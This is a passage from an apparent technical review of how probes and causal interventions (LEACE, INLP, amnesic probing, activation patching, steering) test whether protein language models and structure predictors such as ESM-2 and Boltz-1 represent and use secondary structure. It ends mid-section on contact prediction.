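Shuffling the whole sequence makes no sense for labels on single residues, because a shuffled GB1 has no helix at residue 30 to predict. One could instead keep the 13 residues around position 30 in place and shuffle the rest. If the probe still found the helix as reliably, its prediction would depend on the local sequence and the overall composition.

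### Related proteins

Proteins with a common ancestor, called homologs, usually have similar structures. If the test set contains homologs of the training proteins, a probe can score well by identifying a protein's family and reproducing that family's labels, much as a probe of a text model can memorize labels for individual words. This is a greater risk than memorizing labels for individual amino acids, because there are thousands of families and each has its own pattern of labels.

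The size of the effect depends on how many test proteins have such relatives. If a share $q$ of them do, and the probe's accuracy is $a$ on those and $b$ on the rest, its overall accuracy is

$$qa + (1-q)b$$

If half the test proteins are familiar ($q = 0.5$), an accuracy of 85% could be 95% on those and 75% on the rest. Jedryszek and colleagues split their data by protein without grouping similar sequences, but they found that only 18 of 486 held-out proteins (3.7%) had more than 30% sequence identity to any protein used to fit the probe. If F1 averaged 0.844 on the others, a perfect score on those 18 would raise the overall average only to 0.850. This is approximate because F1 isn't a simple average, but the inflation from these relatives must be small.

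Such a check can still miss distant homologs, which often share a fold at less than 30% sequence identity. A stricter test holds out whole superfamilies or folds, as Rives and colleagues did.

Similar sequences can affect probe scores even when the data contain no natural relatives, as in the stability data mentioned earlier. Joeres and colleagues divided that dataset of mostly designed proteins into designed miniproteins, mutants of 14 of those designs, and mutants of three natural proteins. Probes did worse on the designs without mutants than on the mutants of designs, where they scored about as well as on mutants of natural proteins. None of the designs was in the language models' training data. The probes seem to have done better on the mutants of designs because they had been trained on many near-copies of the test sequences.

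Whether such a score is misleading depends on the claim it is used to support. A researcher can rely on it to rank new mutants of a protein already measured a thousand times, but it is poor evidence that the language model represents stability in a way that applies to any protein.

These splits apply only to the probe, so the language model may still have trained on the test proteins. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* avoids this by using training, validation and test sets with no detectable homology between them, and keeping the same split for training the language model and evaluating it afterwards. Most probing studies don't do this because it requires training a model from scratch.

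*In the twilight zone of protein sequence homology* uses fewer resources by testing existing models on pairs of homologs with decreasing sequence identity. The models, which ranged from millions to billions of parameters, outperformed traditional alignment methods but still performed poorly at very low identity. The paper concludes that they haven't learned enough about structure to recognize homologs when the sequence signal is weak. But the test didn't fit anything to labels, so the hidden states may contain structural information that a probe could have extracted.

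### When the score is too low

A probe's score can also make a model look worse than it is. Jedryszek and colleagues showed this by scoring probes on the same Boltz-1 hidden states against two sources of labels. DSSP labels every residue, here using structures predicted by AlphaFold. SwissProt, the curated part of UniProt, records secondary structure only for regions that experiments have characterized and leaves most residues unlabeled.

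| Property | F1 against DSSP | F1 against SwissProt | "False positives" against SwissProt that DSSP confirms | Share of all unannotated residues with that structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.41 | 90% | 36% |
| Strand | 0.83 | 0.33 | 61% | 10% |

The evaluation counted an error whenever the probe predicted a helix at a residue where SwissProt had no record of one. According to DSSP, nine out of ten of these residues were in a helix, compared with about 36% expected by chance.

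A perfect probe would have the same problem. Suppose a database records a share $r$ of all helical residues and contains no mistakes. A perfect probe finds every recorded helix, so its recall is 1, but only a share $r$ of its predictions count as correct. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.26$, this gives 0.41. A probe that made no errors would score as low as the probe on Boltz-1 if the database recorded about a quarter of the helical residues. Missing labels can also make the probe itself less accurate, because it is trained to label unrecorded helices "not helix".

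The DSSP labels come from predicted structures, and Boltz-1 and AlphaFold may make some of the same mistakes. Jedryszek and colleagues also applied DSSP to Boltz-1's own predictions. This changed the helix score by only about 0.06 to 0.08, far less than the gap between the two label sources. The correction is smaller for strands, since 39% of the apparent false positives remained errors.

Their F1 is also more lenient than the usual one. It counts precision by residue but recall by region, so a single correct residue is enough for a whole helix to count as found. An F1 of 0.85 here isn't comparable with 0.85 computed on individual residues. The comparison between DSSP and SwissProt is still informative because the gap comes mainly from the missing labels.

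Biological labels are often incomplete. DisProt doesn't include every disordered region, and many binding sites and chemical modifications are also unrecorded. A low score for such a property doesn't show that a model fails to represent it, and a difference in score between two properties may only reflect how thoroughly biologists have recorded each one. Comparisons between layers are safer, as long as the probes use the same labels for every layer.

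### Controls to look for in a paper

- **Simple baselines on the same proteins.** These should include amino acid identity, a window of neighboring residues and composition, with the probe's improvement over the best of them.
- **An untrained copy of the network.** Its weights should stay frozen, and the result should be an average over several random initializations.
- **Control labels that fit proteins.** Labels shuffled among residues of the same amino acid are more informative than random labels for each amino acid.
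- **A split by family or fold.** The paper should report how many test proteins still have relatives in the probe's training set, and whether the language model trained on them.
- **A check for missing labels.** If the labels come from a curated database, the authors should test a sample of false positives against a more complete source.
- **A probe for amino acid identity.** A poor score in the early layers usually means that the labels and hidden states are out of line.

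## How can one test whether the model uses what a probe reads?

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that a property is available in the hidden states. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers edit the hidden states during a run and measure how the output changes. The most common edit deletes the direction the probe found, but the property can usually still be read from other directions. Newer methods remove everything a linear probe could use to read the property, though their results also need several checks.

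### Available but unused

Suppose a probe on layer 20 of ESM-2 650M correctly predicts that residue 30 of GB1 is in a helix. The helix label could be a by-product of other information, such as which nearby residues face the sheet, and layers 21 to 33 might use only that other information.

The model might also use the helix information somewhere else. An attention head at layer 12 could have used it already, and the residual stream would still carry it to layer 20. Or the later layers could get it from the hidden states of neighboring residues.

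Finally, $h_{30}$ could contain two copies of the information, with the probe reading one and the later layers using the other. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found such redundancy in BERT. They split each hidden state of 768 numbers into two halves and estimated how much information each half held about a word's depth in the grammatical tree. The halves held 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the whole state held only 2.7. By these estimates, at least 2.1 nats were present in both halves.

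### Five ways to edit a hidden state

**Removing one direction.** If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w$$

The original probe then gives every residue the same score. If the researcher standardized the features before fitting the probe, they must first divide each weight by that feature's standard deviation. Otherwise the edit removes a different direction from the one the probe used.

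**Iterative nullspace projection (INLP).** Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeated the removal. They fitted a linear classifier $W_1$, projected the data onto its nullspace (the directions that $W_1$ ignores), fitted a new classifier $W_2$ to what remained, and continued in the same way. After $m$ rounds the edit is

$$h' = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_2)}\,P_{N(W_1)}\,h, \qquad P_{N(W)} = I - W^{+}W$$

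where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. In one of their tests, a linear classifier could at first distinguish male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%.

**Closed-form linear erasure (LEACE).** *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state. The reason is that the average output of a linear predictor over a class depends only on the class mean. Erasure therefore only has to make the means equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states:

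$$h' = h - A^{+} Q A\,(h - \mu), \qquad A = \left(\Sigma_{hh}^{1/2}\right)^{+}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma_{hh}$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Multiplying by $A$ gives the data equal variance in every direction. $Q$ then picks out the part that covaries with the labels, and $A^{+}$ converts it back to the original scale so that it can be subtracted. With $k$ classes, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ directions, so at most two for helix, strand and coil. In BERT, it removed 17 directions for 18 parts of speech, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information.

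**Activation patching.** The researcher runs the model on input $A$, saves a hidden state, and inserts it into a run on input $B$. Patching can also replace only the component along a unit vector $v$:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

**Steering** adds a chosen direction $v$ to the hidden state $h$ with strength $\alpha$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. For secondary structure, $v$ could be the mean hidden state of helical residues minus that of strand residues.

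### Necessity, sufficiency and site

Removing the information a probe reads tests whether the model's performance suffers without it. Patching and steering test whether changing that information is enough to change the output.

A property can be necessary without being sufficient. To predict the phenylalanine at residue 30, a model might need to represent both that the residue is in a helix and that it faces the sheet. Removing either would hurt the prediction, but inserting "helix" alone wouldn't produce phenylalanine. Information at one site can also be sufficient without being necessary, if another site can supply it when the first one fails.

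Each result applies only to the layer and positions that the researcher edited. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and fitted new probes to the layers after it. These probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the edited layer was one of the first seven, but 17 to 46 points when it was deeper. Later layers can evidently rebuild much of what an edit removes, using other words or traces that the edit missed.

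| Edit | What an effect shows | What no effect leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's direction | The output is sensitive to this direction | The property may remain readable from other directions |
| INLP or LEACE | The output needs linearly readable information at this site, if random removal does less damage | The model may use nonlinear traces or another site |
| Patch the whole hidden state | Something in this state affects the output | A later component may have compensated |
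| Patch or steer along one direction | Pushing along this direction can change the output | The push may be too weak, or the direction wrong |

Patching a whole hidden state can give strong evidence that the model uses that site, but only weak evidence that it uses the property a probe reads there. Jiang tested patching in Mamba-130M, a text model trained further to track whether a binary string contains an odd or even number of ones. Replacing one hidden state near the end of the network closed 97.5% of the gap between the correct answer's scores in the corrupted and clean runs. That state was nearly sufficient for the answer, but the patch transferred everything in it, not only the direction a probe would find.

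### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing to test whether a model needs a property to make its predictions. They first checked that a linear probe could predict the property, then erased it with INLP and measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large edit can hurt performance. In a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its output layer. If this restores performance, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

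At BERT's last layer, erasing coarse parts of speech reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe could predict the ends of phrases at that layer with 83% accuracy, compared with 59% from always guessing the most common label. But erasing that information didn't reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy at all, so its predictions apparently didn't depend on it there.

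Across six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with importance. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-end result alone shows that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

INLP was the weak part of this design. It removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions to erase the grammatical relations between words. Removing those directions reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random ones reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the drop may have had nothing to do with grammar.

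Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with two more precise erasers, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection, the simpler of the two, removes one direction per class, from the mean of all other classes to the mean of that class. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% without any edit. The table gives its accuracy after each erasure and, in parentheses, after removing the same number of random directions.

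| Eraser | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether BERT uses them. With the other two methods, targeted removal always did some damage, while random removal did almost none. BERT appears to use all three properties, but much less than the INLP scores suggest. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one mean projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

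The choice of eraser also affects the layer at which a property seems to matter most. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, erasing with INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 of BERT, and erasing with LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11. So a curve of importance across layers depends on the method, as a curve of probe scores does.

The result also depends on whether the word to be predicted is masked. Elazar and colleagues found that coarse parts of speech mattered most at layer 11 when the word was visible, but around layer 3 and at layer 12 when it was masked. BERT's 94% accuracy was measured on visible words, which it only has to reproduce. Predicting masked words is closer to its training task, and it got only 57% of them right.

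### A label stored twice

Jiang uses a hidden state with two coordinates to show why deleting a probe's direction doesn't test necessity. Let $y$ be a label, and suppose the hidden state stores it twice:

$$h = (y, y)$$

If the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting its direction gives $h' = (0, y)$. The original probe no longer works, but a new probe fitted to $h'$ can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. What happens to the model depends on which coordinate its later layers use:

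| Later layers use | Performance after the edit | Score of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | Collapses | Perfect |
| The second coordinate | Doesn't change | Perfect |

In both cases, one copy of the label $y$ was still available, so neither result shows whether the model needed $y$ itself. A collapse in the score shows only that the model depended on the copy that was removed, and an unchanged score may mean that it used the remaining copy.

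The theorem behind LEACE shows that the problem doesn't require exact copies. If the means of two classes differ by $\delta$, then after the edit they differ by

$$\delta' = \delta - (\hat w \cdot \delta)\,\hat w$$

This is zero only if the probe's direction is parallel to $\delta$. A fitted probe usually points elsewhere, because its direction also depends on how the features vary together. Some linear information then remains, and a new probe may recover nearly all of it. In the two-coordinate example, with $y$ equal to 1 or −1 equally often, $\delta$ is $(2, 2)$. LEACE removes that direction and turns every hidden state into $(0, 0)$ in one step.

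Jiang tested the argument on small sequence models that solve formal tasks, not on protein language models. The tasks included parity, the odd-or-even task, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang deleted the probe's direction and then refitted the probe. Its accuracy stayed at 1.000 in a transformer trained on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a Mamba model trained on parity. In 58 of 60 trained models, the refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original. The same deletion could still reduce a model's own accuracy on the bracket task by nearly a third.

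Jiang then used INLP to remove the subspace containing the linearly readable information, and measured

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after erasure}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

The table gives average results for two pretrained text models that Jiang had fine-tuned on each task. INLP could remove at most 256 of each model's 768 directions.

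| Task | Model | Probe before | Probe after | Relative drop | Drop for random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

The parity results are good evidence that both models used the removed directions, because removing random subspaces of the same size barely reduced performance. The bracket result for Pythia is weaker evidence, since removing random directions also reduced performance sharply. The erasure was usually incomplete, with the probe falling to chance (0.5 for parity and 0.09 for brackets) in only 4 of 16 runs. The drops in performance also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

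For smaller models trained from scratch, Jiang reports that deleting a single direction lowered accuracy on parity by at most 4.9%, while erasing the subspace removed most of the accuracy. But in an appendix, the drops on parity from deleting a single direction are 19% and 32% for two of these architectures. The contrast may therefore be smaller than it appears in the main text, though this doesn't affect the refitting result.

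One small Mamba model is an exception. Removing 23 directions left a new probe with a score of 0.514 on parity, almost exactly chance, yet the model still solved the task. It either used parity information that remained in a nonlinear form or didn't need that information at that layer.

Tucker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of duplicate information by setting a random part of the probe's input to zero during training, so that the probe had to learn to use every copy. Edits based on these probes changed the output of some fine-tuned BERT models on which edits based on ordinary probes had no effect. Training probes this way makes them less likely to miss a copy, but refitting a probe after the edit is still the direct way to check for remaining copies, and it requires only one more fit.

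### What erasure can miss or damage

Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of a concept. After Ravfogel and colleagues had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered the erased label with 85.0% accuracy. The feed-forward parts of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they might use the same traces. There is no general remedy. According to Jiang, earlier work on nonlinear erasure blocked one type of classifier but not others. *LEACE* conjectures that removing a concept against all nonlinear classifiers is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

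Erasure across a whole dataset can also fail within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. In a protein model, helical and strand residues could likewise have the same mean hidden state overall but different means among alanines. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each group of a second label. It also notes that equal class means don't guarantee a chance-level AUC, because AUC depends on ranking. A refitted probe with an AUC slightly above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that LEACE failed.

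Edits can also produce hidden states unlike any the model normally computes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shortens the vector, so repeated projections can shrink it toward zero. Even a precise eraser may do broader damage if researchers apply it to every layer. *LEACE* uses this procedure, which it calls concept scrubbing, to stop later layers from rebuilding the property. It fits the erasers in order from the first layer, so that each one accounts for the earlier edits.

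Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the text model LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces had no effect. In Pythia 6.9B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57. A predictor based only on token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so part of the increase probably comes from hidden states unlike those that arose in training, or from other information that scrubbing removed.

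### Patching through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along one direction can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for helix and −1 for strand, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both, but a positive value would make the model predict amino acids that are common in helices.

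| Hidden state | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Output shifts toward helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strand, no edit | −1 | 0 | No |
| Whole state patched in from a helix | 1 | 0 | No |
| Patched along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The helix state has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the strand state has a component of $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Patching the helix component into the strand state therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\, v = (1, 1)$. The output changes as if the model used this direction to represent helices, although no natural input changes the second coordinate.

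Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in real text models, including in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in their experiment, patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same scale. Researchers had found the direction by searching for one with a large effect, which makes such false positives more likely.

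Comparing the patch with a whole-state patch is a useful but not decisive check. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than patching the whole state. It also cites a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem, and recommend checking how the model writes and uses a direction.

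Disabling a component can also lead to the opposite error, making the component seem unimportant even though the model uses it in every ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that when a researcher disables one component of a text model, later components that are normally inactive can take over its role.

### A test for secondary structure in ESM-2

A researcher could test whether ESM-2 650M uses the secondary structure information at layer 20 when it fills in a masked residue. Before editing anything, a gradient can show whether the prediction loss is sensitive to the relevant directions. If $U$ contains $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's directions, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_i^{(20)}$, the subspace's share of the squared gradient is

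$$\pi = \frac{\sum_i \lVert U^\top g_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}$$

A random subspace would have an average share of $k/d$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. For a three-class probe, this is 2/1,280, or 0.16%. Wang and colleagues compared shares of this kind with random subspaces and control labels in Pythia text models during training. Probe scores usually kept rising, whereas the loss's sensitivity to the probe's directions often peaked early and then fell, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. The gradient covers only very small changes, and a high share is a reason to run the following test, not a substitute for it:

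1. Mask one residue at a time and save its hidden state after layer 20. Keep proteins with the same fold together when splitting the data, and make sure that the probe and the edit apply to the same vector.
2. Fit LEACE to helix, strand and coil labels on the training proteins. This removes at most two directions.
3. Edit the hidden states of the test proteins and fit new probes to them. A linear probe should do no better than guessing, and a small neural network will show how much nonlinear information remains.
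4. Run layers 21 to 33 on the edited states and record the probabilities of the 20 amino acids at each masked position.
5. Repeat the edit with random two-dimensional subspaces of similar variance.
6. Repeat it with LEACE fitted to structure labels shuffled among residues of the same amino acid.
7. Repeat it at all positions and in every layer from 20 onward, so that later layers can't easily rebuild the information.

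The sixth step matters because the hidden state of a masked residue already contains a partial prediction of its amino acid. Alanine is common in helices, so an eraser for "helix" will also remove some of the evidence for alanine. The output would change even if the model had no separate representation of helices. Erasure with the shuffled labels should have the same side effect, so any extra change with the real labels is better evidence that the model uses structure.

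The main output to measure is the average loss in log probability of the true amino acid over the masked positions $M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\left[\log p(x_i) - \log p'(x_i)\right]$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the edit. General damage would also raise $\Delta$, so a second measure should test for the specific change one would expect. Let $f_H(a)$ and $f_E(a)$ be the frequencies of amino acid $a$ in helices and strands in the training proteins. The helix preference of a prediction is

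$$T_i = \sum_{a=1}^{20} p_i(a)\,\log\frac{f_H(a)}{f_E(a)}$$

$T_i$ should normally be higher at helical positions than at strand positions. If ESM-2 uses the erased information, this difference should shrink more than in either control. At residue 30 of GB1, the model should then assign less probability to amino acids that favor helices, such as alanine and leucine, and relatively more to those that favor strands, such as valine and isoleucine.

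If editing only $h_{30}^{(20)}$ changes nothing, that is weak evidence, because attention could bring in the same information from residues 26 and 34. Finding no change after erasing the information at all positions and in all later layers would be much stronger evidence that ESM-2 doesn't use secondary structure from layer 20 onward, provided the neural network probe also fails.

Steering can then test sufficiency. Adding the helix-minus-strand direction at a masked strand residue should raise $T_i$, and subtracting it at a helical residue should lower it. The strength $\alpha$ should be small enough that the hidden state stays within the range that natural proteins produce. The researcher should also patch in whole hidden states from masked helical residues of other proteins. If steering raises $T_i$ but these patches don't, the added direction probably works through a pathway that ESM-2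 doesn't normally use.

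## What have interventions on protein models found?

Researchers can change a predicted protein structure by editing internal states along directions that encode helix, coil, electric charge or distance. Editing along a strand direction had no such effect at any layer tested, although a probe detects strand almost as well. These experiments used structure predictors. In protein language models, researchers have mostly started from an output, such as a predicted contact, and searched for the components that produce it. No study described here erases secondary structure or disorder from a language model and then measures the model's amino acid predictions.

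### What probes read in Boltz-1

The most direct test of a probed property used Boltz-1, a structure predictor that, unlike a protein language model, takes an alignment of related sequences as part of its input. A 48-layer trunk processes this input, and a diffusion module then generates atomic coordinates in 200 steps.

The trunk holds two kinds of vectors. The single representation $s$ has one vector per residue, like the hidden states of a language model. The pair representation $z$ has one vector for every pair of residues. GB1 would have 56 vectors in $s$ and $56 \times 56 = 3{,}136$ in $z$.

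Jedryszek and colleagues fitted linear probes to $s$ and to the diffusion module's own residue vectors. The table gives F1 at the deepest layer they examined in each. A signal peptide is a short stretch of amino acids that marks a protein for export, and a disulfide bond links two cysteines.

| Property | End of the trunk | Diffusion module |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Strand | 0.82 | 0.82 |
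| Coil | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disorder | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Signal peptide | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Disulfide bond | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Amino acid identity | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The diffusion module may still use the properties with low probe scores on the right. It receives the trunk's output, so it could use amino acid identity to place atoms without keeping that identity in its own vectors in a form that a probe can read.

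### Adding a direction

To test influence, Jedryszek and colleagues fitted probe directions for helix, strand and coil on 389 proteins and added them to $s$ in 97 other proteins. With $u$ as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ as the mean vector, the edit is

$$s' = s + k \cdot \text{mean}\left|(s - \mu) \cdot u\right|\, u$$

A dose of $k = 1$ adds one typical deviation along the direction. They then ran DSSP on the predicted structure and compared the share of residues in each state with the share after adding a random direction of the same length. The table gives the effects at the end of the trunk with $k = 16$.

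| Direction | Probe's F1 on the 97 proteins | Change in that state's share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.83 | +0.039 | +0.024 to +0.056 |
| Coil | 0.88 | +0.061 | +0.045 to +0.079 |
| Strand | 0.78 | −0.001 | −0.003 to +0.001 |

In a protein the size of GB1, the helix edit would add about two helical residues. The effects were larger in proteins where Boltz-1 had lower confidence in the structure. In proteins with an average confidence below 75 out of 100, the helix edit added 0.062 and the coil edit 0.094, compared with 0.013 and 0.025 in the others.

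An edit of sixteen typical deviations probably pushes the vectors well outside the range of natural proteins along this one direction, although it amounts to less than a fifth of a vector's total length. Boltz-1's average confidence stayed at about 74, which suggests that the edit didn't simply break the prediction. But the effect of such a large edit is weak evidence of how much the direction contributes in an ordinary run.

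The random directions were a necessary control because they changed structures too. In the second half of the trunk, the helix direction changed the state of about as many residues as a random direction did. The random changes mostly cancelled out, whereas the helix edits produced a net gain in helix.

Jedryszek and colleagues repeated the test at 13 layers, with a separate probe direction for each, and found that the effect depended on depth. Editing along the coil direction first had a detectable effect at layer 24, where it raised the share of coil by 0.094, more than at the end of the trunk. At layer 0, an edit of similar relative size along the helix direction changed the share of helix by only 0.002. The probes' F1 for the three states was between 0.79 and 0.90 at every depth, so their scores alone wouldn't have revealed this difference.

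### Why the strand direction may have failed

At this dose, the strand direction did not raise the share of strand by more than 0.003 at any of the 13 layers. At the end of the trunk, it turned some helix into coil instead. Jedryszek and colleagues suggest that Boltz-1's architecture is the cause. A strand has to pair with another strand, so it depends on pairs of residues, which the trunk represents in $z$. In these layers, information flows from $z$ to $s$ but not back, so an edit to $s$ can't change which residues pair up.

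In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) edited $z$ directly and found some support for this. They studied Boltz-1, OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold2) and ESMFold, which takes its initial $s$ from ESM-2. In all three, a linear probe on late layers of $z$ predicted the distance between two residues with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. They used the probe's direction to try to produce β-hairpins, which are pairs of neighboring strands joined by a short turn, like the first two strands of GB1.

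Researchers started with regions that fold as two helices and chose the pairs of residues that would face each other in a hairpin. They then shifted the vectors for those pairs to represent a distance closer to 5.5 ångströms. Hairpins formed in all three models, most often when the edit covered middle to late layers.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two edits differ in more than their location. The distance edit specified which residues should pair with each other, and the strand direction did not. The failure could also come partly from the scoring. DSSP counts a residue as part of a strand only if hydrogen bonds tie it to a partner. If the edit stretched the chain into the shape of a strand but left it unpaired, DSSP would record the same change from helix to coil that was observed. Measuring the backbone angles in the edited structures would show whether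 this happened.

The same kind of edit could also be tested in ESMFold, where $s$ and $z$ update each other in every layer, so a strand direction added to $s$ early in the trunk could still reach $z$. If the one-way flow in Boltz-1 is the obstacle, the edit should be more likely to work in ESMFold.

### Removing a direction

Jedryszek and colleagues also tested whether Boltz-1 depends on the directions it responds to. They set every residue's component along the helix or coil direction to its average value. This changed the share of helix or coil by at most 0.004 compared with the same edit to a random direction. The result is hard to interpret because a second direction could hold the same information, as in the example of a label stored twice.

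They then made the mean vectors of helix, strand and coil residues equal within each protein, which prevents any linear probe from telling the three states apart. As a control, they made an edit of the same size with the labels shifted along the chain by half its length. The overall amounts of helix and coil again stayed about the same, and the intervals rule out a loss of more than roughly one percentage point. The erasure did affect individual residues, 5.2% of which changed state, compared with 3.4% under the control.

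A separate check showed how much information such an erasure leaves behind. Refitted linear probes had an AUC of 0.500, exactly chance. Quadratic probes, which can also use squares and products of features, still did much better than chance:

| State | AUC before erasure | AUC after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.940 | 0.652 |
| Strand | 0.956 | 0.754 |
| Coil | 0.898 | 0.673 |

The diffusion module is nonlinear and might use these traces. It could also take the information from $z$, which neither edit changed. Jedryszek and colleagues therefore leave open whether Boltz-1 needs secondary structure information in $s$. They also tried the erasure inside the diffusion module, but the control edit alone moved atoms by a median of 8 to 11 ångströms there, far too much for a meaningful comparison.

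### Early chemistry, late geometry

Lu and colleagues patched vectors from one protein into another to find out when a structure predictor determines a protein's shape. In the main experiment, the donor had a hairpin and the target had two helices in the corresponding region of 15 to 20 residues. They also ran the reverse, with helices as donors, for about 10,000 pairings in total.

Replacing both $s$ and $z$ for that region in all 48 blocks of ESMFold's trunk produced the donor's shape in about 40% of cases. A second experiment used only those successful cases and replaced one kind of vector in one block at a time. Replacing $s$ worked in blocks 0 to 7, with a success rate of about 40% at block 0. Replacing $z$ worked from about block 25 and peaked at 22% near block 35. These rates would be less than half as high if measured over all pairings, since about 60% had already been excluded.

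A step in each block of ESMFold explains the switch from $s$ to $z$. The step computes features from $s$, namely the differences and products of the two residues' vectors, and adds them to $z$. (Vig and colleagues gave their contact probe the same kind of features.) When Lu and colleagues blocked this step in the early blocks, patching $s$ almost never produced a hairpin. Blocking it from block 12 onward made no difference, presumably because $z$ already held the necessary information from $s$.

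Electric charge is one property that passes from $s$ to $z$ in this way. Lu and colleagues computed a charge direction by subtracting the mean vector of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged residues. They added this direction to one of two neighboring helices and subtracted it from the other, imitating the attraction between facing strands in many natural hairpins. Doing this in early blocks turned some helical regions into hairpins. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms farther apart on average.

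The intervention shows that ESMFold's output responds to charge in the direction that physics predicts. A probe could have shown only that charge can be read from the model's representations, which is unsurprising because charge depends on the amino acid alone. The edited structures may not be realistic, though. ESMFold had low confidence in them, and a program that designs sequences for a given shape couldn't find sequences that would fold into them.

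Lu and colleagues also patched the hidden states of ESM-2 itself, using donor states from its 33 layers. This rarely produced a hairpin, and they conclude that ESM-2's representations alone don't determine the secondary structure that ESMFold predicts.

That conclusion needs caution because another of their controls suggests a different reason for the failure. When they replaced the target region's amino acids with the donor's and ran ESMFold normally, hairpins formed less often than when they patched the trunk. The rest of the protein evidently has a strong influence on how the region folds, much as the same 11 residues folded differently at two places in GB1. If the donor's own sequence often fails to form a hairpin in its new surroundings, the failure of the donor's hidden states to produce one is weak evidence about what those states contain.

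The experiment also cannot show whether ESM-2 uses structural information in its own predictions, because it measures the output of ESMFold's trunk. The trunk learned from solved structures to use ESM-2's hidden states. Even if patching those states had produced a hairpin every time, that would have shown only that the trunk uses their structural information. ESM-2 might still not use it to fill in a masked residue.

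### From motifs to domains in ESM-2

Contact prediction in ESM-2 is convenient for studying causes because it can switch on suddenly. Zhang and colleagues found that unmasking one more residue next to each of two segments could restore the predicted contact between them. The inputs before and after this unmasking are almost identical, so any difference in the hidden states that affects the contact must come from a few residues.

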